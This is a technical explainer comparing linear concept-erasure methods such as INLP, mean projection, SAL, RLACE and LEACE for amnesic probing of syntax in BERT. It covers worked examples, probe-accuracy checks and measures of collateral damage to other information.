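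With more than two classes, deleting the differences between class means one after another can fail, because the differences are usually not at right angles to one another. For example, three classes might have means at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Deleting the direction (1, 0), the difference between the first two, moves the means to (0, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1). Deleting (1, 1), the original difference between the first and third, then moves the third mean to (−½, ½), still apart from the other two. Deleting the whole space that the differences span in one projection avoids this, as does recomputing the means after each step.

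SAL, introduced by Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, finds that space by applying singular value decomposition to the cross-covariance matrix C. This gives orthogonal directions ordered by their singular values, which measure how strongly each direction covaries with the labels. SAL deletes the first k directions. If k equals the rank of C, the deleted directions span all its columns, so the method achieves linear guardedness. *LEACE* calls this version full-rank SAL. It is the same eraser as mean projection carried out in one step, because only one orthogonal projection has a given null space.

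Shao and colleagues sometimes used less than the full rank. They chose k with a threshold, stopping when the largest singular value exceeded the next one by a set factor. This is risky for syntax because some tags are very rare. The length of a class's column is proportional to its share of the tokens, so if two tags' means are equally far from the overall mean, a tag that covers 0.1% of the tokens has a column a hundredth as long as one that covers 10%. A threshold could easily leave the rare tag's direction in place.

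In their test on gender in GloVe vectors, deleting the first direction had no effect on a linear classifier, while deleting two brought its accuracy down to 50.2%. In theory, deleting one direction should be enough for a property with two values. This is probably because they did not centre the data, although their derivation assumes they did. The matrix would then contain the two class means instead of the difference between them, and its first direction could be mostly what the two means have in common.

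The theorem also determines RLACE's optimal solution for two classes and k = 1. At best, RLACE leaves the logistic probe no better than a constant guess, which requires the classes to have equal means after projection. The deleted direction must then be the difference between the original means, so the exact rank-1 solution is mean projection. The formula that Ravfogel and colleagues proved for regression therefore holds for classification too.

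By the same reasoning, with many classes, only full-rank SAL meets the requirements if k equals the rank of C. If an RLACE run on dependency labels with k = 40 trained perfectly, and the 41 class means differed along 40 directions, it would return the same projection that mean projection computes from those 41 means. RLACE could find a different projection only with a smaller k, which would leave part of the property decodable.

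Mean projection and LEACE delete the same space, so each one's output is a linear function of the other's. A linear probe trained from scratch on either output can therefore make the same predictions, apart from any effect of penalties on large weights. The choice between them matters when the edited vectors go into a network that isn't retrained, such as the rest of BERT. That network was trained on the original vectors, and LEACE's output stays closer to them.

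The two methods coincide if the data are centred and already white. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026), a study of methods for steering generative models, proves this for two-valued concepts. More generally, for two classes and centred data, the methods coincide whenever the difference between the class means is an eigenvector of S, meaning it lies along one of the main axes of the cloud of points.

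The optimal b in the LEACE formula keeps the overall mean unchanged. Plain mean projection and SAL have no such term, so they also delete whatever part of the mean lies in the deleted space. This would shift all the representations that a frozen network receives, but it is easy to fix by subtracting the mean before the projection and adding it back afterwards.

### Four points through every method

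*LEACE* includes a small example that allows all these methods to be compared by hand. Let X₁ and Z be independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let X₂ = X₁ + Z. The representation is (X₁, X₂) and the label to erase is Z. There are four equally likely cases:

| Representation | Label Z |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 |
| (1, 0) | −1 |
| (−1, 0) | +1 |
| (−1, −2) | −1 |

The first coordinate contains no information about Z on its own. The coordinates have variances 1 and 2 and covariance 1, and their covariances with the label are 0 and 1.

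For INLP, the best regression weights are (−1, 1), since X₂ − X₁ is exactly Z, and an SVM picks the same direction. Deleting that direction replaces both coordinates with their average. The result depends only on X₁ + X₂, which equals 2X₁ + Z and still contains the label. This sum has a covariance of 1 with Z and a variance of 5, so a regression can predict the label with an R² of 0.2. A classifier can still label three of the four points correctly. INLP therefore runs a second round, which deletes the only remaining dimension and sends every point to (0, 0).

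The class means, (0, 1) and (0, −1), differ only in the second coordinate, so mean projection deletes X₂ and keeps X₁. SAL gets the same direction from the only column of the cross-covariance matrix, and an exact rank-1 RLACE would have to find it too.

LEACE also deletes the vertical direction, but it fills in the second coordinate with the best prediction from the first. Because Z has mean zero for every value of X₁, the best prediction of X₂ is X₁. The simplified formula gives the same answer. With c = (0, 1), β = (−1, 1) and βᵀc = 1, LEACE subtracts X₂ − X₁ from the second coordinate.

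| Method | Output | R² left for Z | Dimensions removed | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (X₁ + X₂)/2 in both coordinates | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Mean projection, SAL, exact rank-1 RLACE | (X₁, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| LEACE | (X₁, X₁) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

INLP's first round changes the data less than any other method does, because it removes a direction along which the points barely vary. But by the end, INLP has also erased X₁, which is unrelated to the label.

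If 10 were added to every X₂, mean projection without a bias term would still set the second coordinate to zero, but the mean squared change would rise from 2 to 102. With LEACE it would stay at 1, because LEACE centres the data.

### Collecting the averages

LEACE needs only μ, S and C from the data. A program can add each batch of representations to running totals and then discard it, which *LEACE* calls streaming. For dependency labels in BERT, S and C together have about 620,000 entries, whereas the representations of 100,000 tokens contain nearly 77 million numbers. Mean projection needs even less, just a running total and a count for each class. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend trying mean projection first because it is simpler and takes less computation, and adding LEACE if the control tests raise doubts.

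A few outliers can pull a class mean away from most of the class. Mean projection then deletes a direction whose removal does little to make most of the two classes overlap. LEACE uses the same means, so it has the same weakness, and outliers can also distort S.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed replacing the mean with the Tukey median, a centre point chosen so that any flat cut through it leaves as many points as possible on each side. They proved that after projecting along the difference between the two classes' Tukey medians, every linear classifier must make at least n/(d + 1) mistakes, where n is the size of the smaller class and d is the number of dimensions. No single projection can guarantee much more for all possible data. With 768 dimensions, this minimum is only about 0.13% of the smaller class. The Tukey median is also very slow to compute in so many dimensions, so they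 recommend mean projection in practice.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues suggest detecting outliers and dropping them before computing the means. By the guardedness theorem, some linear probe can beat a constant guess unless the class means are equal over all the data. Dropping outliers therefore guarantees linear erasure only for the trimmed sample, and matching Tukey medians doesn't guarantee it at all.

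### Oblique projections can lengthen vectors

An orthogonal projection never makes a vector longer. An oblique one can: in the four-point example, LEACE sends (1, 0) to (1, 1). *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) works out how large the effect can be. Suppose a linear map deletes one direction entirely and keeps another exactly as it was, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. The map must then stretch some vectors by a factor of at least

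1 / √(1 − ρ²).

This is about 2.3 for ρ = 0.9 and about 7.1 for ρ = 0.99. The four-point example fits the formula. LEACE deletes (0, 1) and keeps (1, 1), the cosine is 1/√2, and the factor is √2.

*LEACE* reports that in early experiments that erased part of speech at every layer of a language model, this made the vectors at certain layers of some models grow out of control, until the program returned values that were not numbers. This never happened with SAL, although SAL usually damaged the models more.

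The fix is to mix the two projections. If P is the LEACE matrix and Q the orthogonal one, then

P′ = αP + (1 − α)Q

also sends every column of C to zero, so the mixture still guarantees erasure. The program compares the total variance of the representations before and after LEACE. If the variance has grown, it solves a quadratic equation for the α that brings it back to the original level. The mixture never changes the data more than Q does. In the four-point example, an equal mix returns (X₁, X₁/2) and costs 1.25, between LEACE's 1 and mean projection's 2.

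With exact arithmetic, though, LEACE could never increase the total variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of the data used to fit it. Each coordinate it returns is a least-squares prediction of the original coordinate, and such a prediction can't vary more than the original does. Individual vectors can still get longer. Any growth in total variance in this comparison is therefore probably due to rounding errors, which can be serious when S is nearly singular. The comparison would also miss any very long vectors that LEACE produces on text that differs from the fitting sample.

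### Using more labels: Oracle LEACE and SPLINCE

LEACE needs labels for fitting but not afterwards. If the researcher knows the label of every token that will go through the eraser, as with an annotated treebank, an even smaller edit is possible. Oracle LEACE predicts the representation from the label by least squares, subtracts the prediction and adds the overall mean back:

x′ = x − C S_Z⁺ (z − E[Z]),

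where z is the token's label vector and S_Z⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the labels' own covariance matrix. With one label per class, the prediction is just the class mean. Oracle LEACE therefore slides each class as a block until its mean sits on the overall mean. For two equally common classes, it moves each of them half the distance between the means. It doesn't flatten the data or delete any direction.

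In the four-point example, Oracle LEACE returns (X₁, X₁) with a mean squared change of 1, as LEACE does, because a linear function of the representation predicts the label perfectly. Usually no linear function does, and LEACE then has to change the data more than Oracle LEACE. For a two-valued property, the two formulas imply that LEACE's mean squared change is Oracle LEACE's divided by R², the share of the label's variance that a linear regression can explain. If a regression explains half of the variance, LEACE's mean squared change is twice Oracle LEACE's.

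EleutherAI warns that Oracle LEACE may leave nonlinear traces of the label in the edited vectors, because each edit depends on the label. No linear probe can find these traces, but in preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited vectors often recovered the property better than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE can't add information in this way because it applies the same function to every token, without using the label. EleutherAI expects Oracle LEACE to be most useful with a frozen model, such as the one in an amnesic test, because a frozen model can't learn to use the traces.

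SPLINCE, a method from 2025, instead uses a second set of labels to preserve information about a task. He and colleagues describe it as achieving linear guardedness for one property while preserving the covariance between the representation and a task label. P must therefore send the columns of C to zero and leave the corresponding columns for the task unchanged.

Suppose the task in the four-point example is to predict X₂ itself. The covariances of X₁ and X₂ with this target are 1 and 2. LEACE preserves the first but lowers the second to 1, because X₂ is partly Z. To keep both, the eraser must map (0, 1) to zero and leave (1, 2) unchanged. Only one matrix does this, and it returns (X₁, 2X₁). The mean squared change it makes to the representation is 2, twice that of LEACE, and it stretches (1, 0) to (1, 2).

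The two requirements sometimes contradict each other. No eraser can remove c-pos and preserve the covariances with f-pos, because each coarse tag is a union of fine tags, so its column in C is the sum of their columns. Even when both requirements can be met, researchers using amnesic probing have to decide which other information to preserve. Preserving word position while erasing dependency labels might address the concern that the two are correlated, but the eraser would then keep some information that also helps identify the dependency label.

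### When LEACE erases everything

The rank of C grows with the number of classes. If it reaches 768, the columns of C span the whole space and only the zero matrix satisfies PC = 0. LEACE then replaces every representation with the overall mean, and mean projection and full-rank SAL also erase all the information.

Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, compare a vector of four independent factors with a second vector that represents what a medical expert would record. One factor appears unchanged in both vectors, another has a correlation of 0.7 with its counterpart, and the other two have correlations of 0.3. They treat the expert's four numbers as the concept to erase and apply the form of LEACE for numerical properties. The result is zero in all four coordinates, so a factor with a correlation of 0.3 is removed as completely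 as one with a correlation of 1.

Tello Ayala and colleagues propose deleting only the directions whose correlation with the concept is above a chosen threshold. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 removes the first two factors and leaves the two weakly related ones intact. This method does not guarantee linear guardedness, since a linear probe can still use the correlations below the threshold.

Exact erasure ignores how strong an association is, as the four-dimensional case illustrates. Even if a researcher gave BERT's tokens 41 labels at random, the class means would differ slightly by chance, and LEACE would delete 40 dimensions.

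Each of the three syntactic properties requires at most 44 dimensions, well below the limit. Word identity would almost certainly exceed it, because BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries and their means would span all 768 dimensions. Combined syntactic labels could also exceed it, since pairing the 41 dependency labels with the 45 fine tags gives 1,845 possible classes, although many of the pairs never occur. Erasing the two properties together, with a separate set of labels for each, removes at most 84 dimensions, but a linear probe may still be able to detect particular combinations of the two.

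## Checking that linearly decodable syntax is gone

An amnesic test needs evidence that the eraser removed the property. The usual check is to train a new linear probe on erased representations, test it on text not used to fit the eraser or the probe, and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common class. If a part-of-speech probe is no more accurate than labelling every word "noun", the erased representations have not helped it identify parts of speech.

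The baseline has to be the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, because a probe can learn label frequencies even from representations that contain no information about the labels. With 41 dependency labels, this baseline is 11.44%, while picking a label at random would be right 2.4% of the time. Using 2.4% as the baseline would make even perfect erasure look like a failure, because the probe could still reach 11.44%.

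### Why the probe has to be new

A probe trained before erasure can fail on the edited vectors even if they still contain all the information. For example, multiplying every representation by −1 would ruin an old probe's predictions, but a new probe would learn the opposite weights. Reusing a probe is pointless with INLP because each round deletes the directions that the round's probe depends on. After Fabien Roger deleted one classifier's direction from GPT-2's vectors, a new classifier was still 90% accurate.

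Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) report an even larger gap in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They used steering, which changes the value of a property instead of deleting it, to turn "toxic" internal states of the language model Qwen2.5-7B into "non-toxic" ones. One method they tested, activation addition, shifts states by a fixed vector. After this shift, a probe trained on the original states labelled 99.4% of the converted toxic states non-toxic, but new probes trained on the edited states recovered toxicity 100% of the time, compared with 86.8% for unedited states. The shift probably made the two groups easier to tell apart.

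Newly trained probes can also miss information. Another steering method, MiMiC, matches the mean and covariance of one class to those of the other. Probes trained on its output recovered toxicity 71.3% of the time. When Simai and colleagues reversed the edit mathematically and trained probes again, the figure rose to 84.9%. Because the edit was reversible, it had not destroyed any information, so the first probes must have missed some of what remained.

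A probe trained before erasure is still useful for testing whether a component that isn't retrained afterward can use the edited vectors. The rest of BERT is one such component. But such a component may fail only because the edited vectors are in a format it wasn't trained on, so a failure doesn't prove that the property is gone.

### Probe accuracy after INLP, mean projection and LEACE

Elazar and colleagues used probe accuracy to decide when to stop INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran a separate check after erasure for all three methods. They used the original English treebank data, with 39,832 training sentences (about 1.1 million tokens) and 1,700 test sentences (47,095 tokens). Their probe was a scikit-learn linear classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent.

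They tested three of the six properties in the original study. They could not get the data for the other three (named entities, phrase starts and phrase ends), and expected little from them because INLP had given no clear results on those properties. They published figures from a single run, but report that repeated runs, mainly of INLP, gave similar results.

The table shows the probe's accuracy in percent for unmasked words.

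| | dep | f-pos | c-pos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common class | 11.44 | 13.22 | 31.76 |
| Before erasure | 76.77 | 90.04 | 92.44 |
| After INLP | 9.73 | 10.79 | 33.91 |
| After mean projection | 14.33 | 16.66 | 24.06 |
| After LEACE | 14.33 | 16.28 | 25.87 |

All three erasers removed more than 95% of the probe's advantage over the majority guess, but each left the probe above that baseline for at least one property. INLP did so for c-pos, where it used all 20 of its rounds. Mean projection and LEACE did so for dep and f-pos, and neither would have passed on those properties under the one-point threshold that Elazar and colleagues used for INLP.

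These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance in which sentences were tested. With 47,095 test tokens, the standard error of an accuracy near 11% is only about 0.15 percentage points, or somewhat more if errors cluster within sentences. Accuracy after mean projection or LEACE is about three percentage points above the majority baseline.

The differences between mean projection and LEACE, on the other hand, are too small to matter. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues retrained the probe on the unedited vectors when they added LEACE to the study, and got 74.65%, 89.03% and 92.01%. The vectors were the same as before, so retraining alone can move the result by up to two points. Mean projection and LEACE never differ by that much, as theory predicts, because each one's output is a linear function of the other's. (The paper's text names mean projection as slightly better for f-pos and LEACE as slightly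 better for c-pos, but the figures show the reverse.)

INLP's low scores on dep and f-pos are less impressive than they look, because any eraser that deletes most of the representation will make a probe fail. Accuracy below the majority baseline doesn't mean the erasure was especially thorough either. After mean projection, the c-pos probe was right 24.06% of the time, while always guessing the most common tag would have been right 31.76% of the time.

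Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the check with the words masked. For dep, f-pos and c-pos, the probe scored 11.07%, 11.51% and 27.5% after INLP, and 15.44%, 15.94% and 25.7% after mean projection. The published LEACE row gives 25.69%, 16.13% and 16.14%, which would mean that LEACE left dependency labels much easier to decode than mean projection did.

The dep and c-pos figures in that row are almost certainly swapped. The figures for the unedited vectors in the LEACE run also seem to be swapped, since they are 83.88% for dep and 72.39% for c-pos, compared with 72.87% and 84.44% in the earlier run. Swapping the columns back gives LEACE 16.14% for dep and 25.69% for c-pos, both within a percentage point of the mean projection figures.

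*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* also checked LEACE with a new linear probe, but its score is harder to interpret because a sentence counted as correct only if the probe labelled every word correctly. After LEACE, this happened in 0% of test sentences in almost every condition, and in 9.7% at most.

One of the study's example sentences, "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat", has ten words. If mistakes were independent, a probe that labelled 63% of words correctly would get all ten right only 1% of the time, and a score of 9.7% would correspond to about 79% of words. A score of 0% is therefore compatible with a good deal of remaining syntax. Reporting per-word accuracy next to the majority figure would have shown whether any remained.

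### Why a perfect eraser can miss the majority figure

A probe accuracy of 14.33% is consistent with LEACE's guarantee, even though the most common class covers only 11.44% of the data. The guarantee applies only to convex losses on the fitting sample, and accuracy is not a convex loss.

The sample matters most for rare classes. If LEACE estimates the mean of a class from n tokens, then in whitened coordinates, where every direction has a variance of 1, each of the 768 coordinates of the estimate is typically off by about 1/√n. This puts the estimated mean about √(768/n) from the true mean. The distance is a negligible 0.09 standard deviations for a class with 100,000 tokens, but 0.88 for a class with 1,000. A probe trained on other text could use a gap of that size. However, rare classes contribute little to overall accuracy, so with a million training tokens this error probably explains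 only a small part of the three points.

A probe trained on the same tokens as the eraser could not use the gap between the means, because the means are exactly equal in that sample. He and colleagues point out that such a probe must fail if its loss is strictly convex and training reaches the optimum. Its failure therefore provides no evidence about new text. Even testing a probe on new text shows only how well that probe does.

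The mismatch between accuracy and convex loss, illustrated earlier with ten nouns and ten verbs, can have a much larger effect. A symmetric version of that example, with two equally common classes, shows what it does to a probe during training:

- Class A is at +1 for 90% of its tokens and at −9 for the other 10%.
- Class B is at −1 for 90% of its tokens and at +9 for the other 10%.

Both classes have a mean of zero on this coordinate, so the coordinate linearly guards the class. Yet the rule "A if above zero" is right 90% of the time, and the coordinate's AUROC, the ranking score that He and colleagues warn about, is 81%.

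Suppose logistic regression multiplies the coordinate by a weight w and turns the result into a probability for class A. The table shows its average loss and accuracy.

| Weight w | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant guess) | 0.693 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.693 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.704 | 90% |
| 1 | 1.182 | 90% |
| −0.1 | 0.704 | 10% |

The constant guess has the lowest loss, as the theorem requires. But moving the weight slightly away from zero hardly changes the loss, while the accuracy jumps from 50% to 90% or 10%, depending on the weight's sign. If training stops just short of the optimum, the tiny weight that remains determines the accuracy.

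Something similar could explain why some probes in the BERT comparison scored above the majority figure and others below it. By default, scikit-learn's SGD classifier trains a separate yes-or-no SVM for each class and picks the class with the highest score. After perfect erasure, the optimal SVM for a class that covers less than half of the tokens gives every token a score of −1, meaning "no". All the classes then tie, and small leftover weights determine which one is picked. If Dobrzeniecka and colleagues kept this default, nothing in the training would have specifically favored the most common class.

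If the probe's loss were no lower than that of the best constant guess, its extra accuracy would be compatible with perfect linear erasure. A lower loss on new text would mean that the class means still differ there. The published comparison includes only accuracies, so both explanations remain possible.

When the means are only nearly equal, a classifier can have perfect accuracy even though its loss is arbitrarily close to that of a coin toss. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) describes this case, which occurs if the classifier always gives the correct class a probability just above one half. If the means are exactly equal, perfect accuracy is impossible, because a threshold with every A on one side and every B on the other would also separate their means.

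The same paper therefore defines a second kind of guardedness by how much more accurate the best classifier is than always guessing the majority class. If that difference is at most ε and the two classes are equally common, the predictions of any linear binary classifier trained on the data for another task are independent of the property to within 4ε. This is a reason to keep reporting accuracy alongside the loss in an amnesic test.

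### What nonlinear probes still find

Linear erasers do not protect against nonlinear probes, which in practice recover nearly all of the erased information. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, trained small neural networks on vectors before and after LEACE. The table gives the networks' accuracy in percent.

| Property and data | Before | After LEACE | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
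| Gender, BERT vectors of biographies | 99.4 | 98.6 | 53.5 |
| Gender, GloVe word vectors | 100 | 96.3 | 50 |
| Dialect as a stand-in for race, tweets | 88.0 | 84.5 | 50 |

LEACE did make the information harder to extract. Saillenfest and Lemberger also measured description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using a probe, which is higher when the labels are harder for the probe to learn. For gender in the biographies, LEACE raised it from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits, and their own nonlinear eraser raised it to more than 190.

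These figures are for gender and race, so they don't measure how much part-of-speech information survives LEACE in BERT. They do show that a linear probe's failure is no evidence that nonlinearly encoded information is gone. The study of translation and parsing models is therefore not justified in concluding from its linear probe that the influence of nonlinearly encoded syntax should be negligible.

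Nonlinear erasers are hard to use in an amnesic test. Saillenfest and Lemberger's eraser is an orthogonal projection that matches the classes' whole distributions, not only their means. It had to reduce 768 dimensions to 150 to bring the accuracy of predicting gender in the BERT biographies down to 55.9%, and this lowered the accuracy of predicting profession from 80.0% to 65.5%. If erasing part of speech removed as many dimensions, the test would have the same problem as with INLP, where a drop in word prediction could come from almost anything.

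Simai and colleagues do better with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each vector into a code and reconstructs it from that code and the concept label. Training penalises statistical dependence between the code and the label. On BERT, neural probes identified gender only about 56% of the time (always guessing "male" would give 53.7%), while profession accuracy stayed at about 74%. The erasure is still incomplete. For race in tweets, a statistical test detected remaining dependence in 10 to 13 of 20 samples of size 5,000, depending on the dataset.

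But the erased code has 512 numbers, and BERT's next layer takes 768. A researcher would have to turn the code back into a full vector, and this step alone can do a lot of damage. Simai and colleagues replaced the final states of Qwen2.5-7B with reconstructed ones at every step of text generation. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the resulting text is, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Reconstructing the states without changing any concept was similarly harmful. In an amnesic test, this damage would make any erased property seem important.

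After erasure at an early layer, later layers can make the surviving nonlinear information linearly decodable again. If the experimenter edits only some tokens, information can also return from the others. Simai and colleagues intervened after the last layer because attention, which mixes information between tokens, partly undid their edits at earlier layers.

Even at BERT's last layer, erasing linearly decodable part of speech doesn't guarantee that part of speech no longer affects which word the model predicts. Suppose that after erasure one coordinate, x, is 0 for every noun and either +2 or −2, equally often, for verbs. The means are equal, so a linear probe for part of speech gains nothing from x. Now suppose the model predicts whichever of three words scores highest, and the scores are x − 1, −x − 1 and 0. It predicts the third word for every noun and one of the first two for every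 verb. Each score is a linear function of x, but taking the highest is not a linear operation, and BERT takes the highest of about 30,000 scores. If predictions change little after LEACE, the model may therefore still be using part of speech.

### When probes and similarity tests disagree

The results of any probe, linear or not, depend on how well it was trained. *Is Probing All You Need?* (Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty, 2023) compared linear probes with "indicator tasks", which measure a property directly from the similarities between vectors, without any training.

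The first case was gender bias in BERT's vectors for words that are not explicitly gendered, such as "engineer" and "lipstick". After RLACE, a linear probe's accuracy in telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, but indicators of bias barely changed. The correlation between a word's original bias and the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours fell from 0.638 to 0.601. A measure of how unevenly words associate with career and family fell from 1.17 to 1.13.

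Levy and colleagues conclude that the indicators detect bias that the probe misses. They may be right, but the indicators can't distinguish gender bias from other similarities between words. For example, "lipstick" and "skirts" could remain neighbours because both concern appearance, even if the vectors contained no trace of gender.

The second case is closer to syntax. Levy and colleagues extended INLP to erase several properties of word forms, including tense, number and person, and compared two versions:

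- The regressive version erases one property, then fits the eraser for the next on the vectors that remain.
- The non-regressive version fits every eraser on the original vectors and multiplies the projections together at the end.

The indicator uses sets of four words, such as "walked", "hiked", "strolling" and "bumped". Here "strolling" differs from the others in form, and "bumped" differs in meaning. The indicator picks the word least similar to the others. If an eraser has removed word form and kept meaning, the indicator should pick "bumped".

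The table shows the English results in percent. The probe's F1 score combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. For the probe, the last column gives the score of a random guess; for the indicator, it gives the result of replacing every word with its dictionary form.

| | Before | Regressive | Non-regressive | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe F1 for word form | 92.8 | 46.4 | 64.2 | 37.5 |
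| Picks the odd form | 9.4 | 20.2 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Picks the odd meaning | 77.5 | 41.1 | 88.7 | 87.8 |

The regressive version does better than the non-regressive one on the probe but worse on the indicator. The same is true for Hebrew and Spanish. Levy and colleagues favour the indicator, mainly because it tests whether meaning survived as well as whether form was erased.

Neither version is good enough for an amnesic test, though, because a linear probe can still decode word form after both. The non-regressive version leaves more word form decodable, perhaps because separately fitted projections are usually not at right angles, so a later one can partly undo an earlier one. The indicator doesn't change this conclusion, because word forms can still be detectable when similar meanings are closer together than similar forms.

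The rise from 9.4% to 20.2% may reflect lost information, so it does not show that the regressive version made word form more prominent. Picking one of four words at random would select the odd form 25% of the time, so an eraser that simply destroyed information would push the score up towards 25%. The fall from 77.5% to 41.1% on meaning suggests that this happened, and a probe for word form could not have detected the loss.

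## Counting the dimensions removed and measuring damage to other information

A new probe's failure after erasure shows at most that the property is gone, and doesn't show what other information was lost. The simplest check for other losses is to count the dimensions the eraser deleted. Finding out what information those dimensions contained is harder, and each method misses something.

### Directions supplied and rank removed

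The number of directions removed is only an upper bound on the damage, because directions can repeat one another. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report both this number and the drop in the rank of the test data. The table gives their figures for unmasked words.

| | dep | f-pos | c-pos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions, INLP | 779 | 765 | 240 |
| Directions, mean projection and LEACE | 41 | 45 | 12 |
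| Rank lost, INLP | 629 | 617 | 198 |
| Rank lost, mean projection | 12 | 16 | −17 |
| Rank lost, LEACE | 31 | 34 | 9 |

The data had a measured rank of 739 before erasure. INLP reduced the rank to 110 when erasing dependency labels and 122 when erasing f-pos, whereas LEACE kept it above 700 in every case.

This gap makes the random control for INLP unfair. Deleting 779 random directions removes the whole representation, while deleting INLP's 779 leaves 110 dimensions. The mismatch is larger for f-pos on masked words, where INLP collected 900 directions but lowered the rank by only 440, from 760 to 320. A fairer control would lower the rank by the same amount as INLP. The problem hardly arises for mean projection and LEACE, because the number of directions and the rank removed are nearly the same.

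The figure of −17 implies that mean projection added 17 dimensions to the data when it erased c-pos, which is impossible because multiplying data by a matrix can't increase its rank. The arithmetic points to an error in the starting count, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues suggest that the projection may have removed noise. Subtracting the three changes from 739 leaves 727, 723 and 756, which equal 768 minus 41, 45 and 12. With masked words, subtracting the losses of 33, 37 and 4 from the starting rank of 760 leaves the same three numbers. The final ranks therefore include every dimension that mean projection did not delete, and the initial ranks of 739 and 760 were too low.

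The dimension counts were probably too low because NumPy, the software library used to compute them, leaves out weak dimensions. By default it ignores any dimension whose singular value, a measure of the data's size along it, is below a threshold tied to the largest singular value. For about 47,000 tokens stored as 32-bit numbers, the threshold is about 0.6% of the largest value. If BERT's vectors share a large component, that component raises the threshold and weak dimensions are not counted. Mean projection without a bias term removes much of the shared component, which lowers the threshold so that the weak dimensions are counted again. LEACE keeps the mean, so the threshold stays high and its counts stay low.

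Mean projection therefore actually removed 41, 45 and 12 dimensions, one more in each case than the class means require, perhaps because rounding errors made the redundant direction look independent. LEACE's figures of 31, 34 and 9 are probably underestimates, though the true values can't exceed 40, 44 and 11. These discrepancies don't change the comparison with INLP, which removed hundreds of dimensions.

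The same contrast appears in newer models for a very different property, the correctness of a model's answer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) studies classifiers that detect this from the language model's internal vectors. Deleting one RLACE direction reduced detection to chance in all five models tested. After 32 rounds of INLP, the AUROC was still between 0.58 and 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

### Cosine similarity and mean squared change

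Rank counts a dimension that barely varies the same as one that dominates the representation. Cosine similarity between each vector and its edited version also reflects how large the removed components are. The table gives the average similarities for unmasked words.

| | dep | f-pos | c-pos |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Mean projection | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| LEACE | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
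| Same number of random directions as mean projection | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The published LEACE row is 0.92, 0.95 and 0.89, but the last two figures are almost certainly swapped. The random control for LEACE has the same odd order (0.97, 0.99 and 0.97), which would mean that deleting 45 random directions changed the vectors less than deleting 12. In the masked run, LEACE's cosine is highest for c-pos, as expected.

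An orthogonal projection deletes a part of the vector that is at a right angle to the part that remains, so the cosine between the original and edited vectors equals the remaining length divided by the original length. The square of the cosine is the share of squared length that remains. If the deleted directions are random and m of 768 dimensions remain, the cosine should be about √(m/768). Deleting 41 random directions should therefore give a cosine of about 0.97, which matches the measured value.

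INLP on dependency labels kept only about a tenth of the vectors' squared length. INLP on c-pos and mean projection on f-pos have the same cosine, 0.80, although INLP deleted about 200 dimensions and mean projection 45. Judged by cosine similarity alone, they would be equally damaging. For c-pos, INLP's cosine is close to the 0.83 that results from deleting 240 random directions, so most of the dimensions it deleted seem to have held no more of the squared length than an average dimension.

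The mean of the vectors also distorts the cosine similarity between representations before and after erasure. It is the same for every token, so it can't distinguish one word from another, yet deleting it lowers the cosine. Adding a large constant vector to all representations before and after erasure would push every cosine towards 1 without changing what the eraser removed. Some of LEACE's advantage over mean projection may come from keeping the mean, which mean projection would also do with a bias term.

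Mean squared change, the average squared distance that vectors move, is unaffected by such a shift if the eraser centres the data. *LEACE* uses it to compare erasers on BERT vectors, plotting it against how well a classifier can still predict gender. But LEACE makes this number as small as any affine eraser can while achieving linear guardedness, so its low score follows from the formula and is little evidence about harm. A small movement can matter more than a large one if it is along a direction that the next layer depends on more.

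### Predicting professions after erasing gender

A more direct test is to erase one property and measure performance on a task that needs other information. Ravfogel and colleagues did this in 2022 with short biographies from the web, each labelled with its subject's gender and profession. They took one BERT vector per biography, compressed it from 768 dimensions to 300, erased gender, and refitted a linear classifier for profession. The table shows accuracy in percent.

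| Eraser | Dimensions removed | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.32 | 79.14 |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.48 | 78.86 |
| INLP | 1 | 98.98 | 79.09 |
| RLACE | 100 | 52.77 | 77.28 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.21 | 71.94 |

Always guessing the most common class would give 53.52% accuracy for gender and 30% for profession. RLACE reduced gender accuracy to that level by removing one dimension, and profession accuracy fell by 0.3 points. INLP had to remove about 100 dimensions to do the same, and profession accuracy fell by more than seven points.

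The two rows with 100 dimensions show that the number of dimensions removed doesn't explain all the damage. RLACE lost less than two points after deleting as many dimensions as INLP. This is probably because removing one direction is enough to erase gender, so RLACE's other 99 were close to arbitrary. Each of INLP's directions came from a classifier trained to predict gender from the information that remained. Some professions employ mostly men or mostly women, so the classifier could use profession to predict gender, and INLP then deleted that information about profession.

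On the same biographies, LEACE lowered profession accuracy from 79.3% to 78.1% when the classifier was refitted after erasure. A classifier trained on the original vectors scored 77.3% after erasure, but the refitted figure is the fairer one to compare with RLACE's 78.86%. A perfect rank-1 RLACE and LEACE delete the same direction, so the remaining difference probably comes from the two studies' training and data preparation rather than from the erasers.

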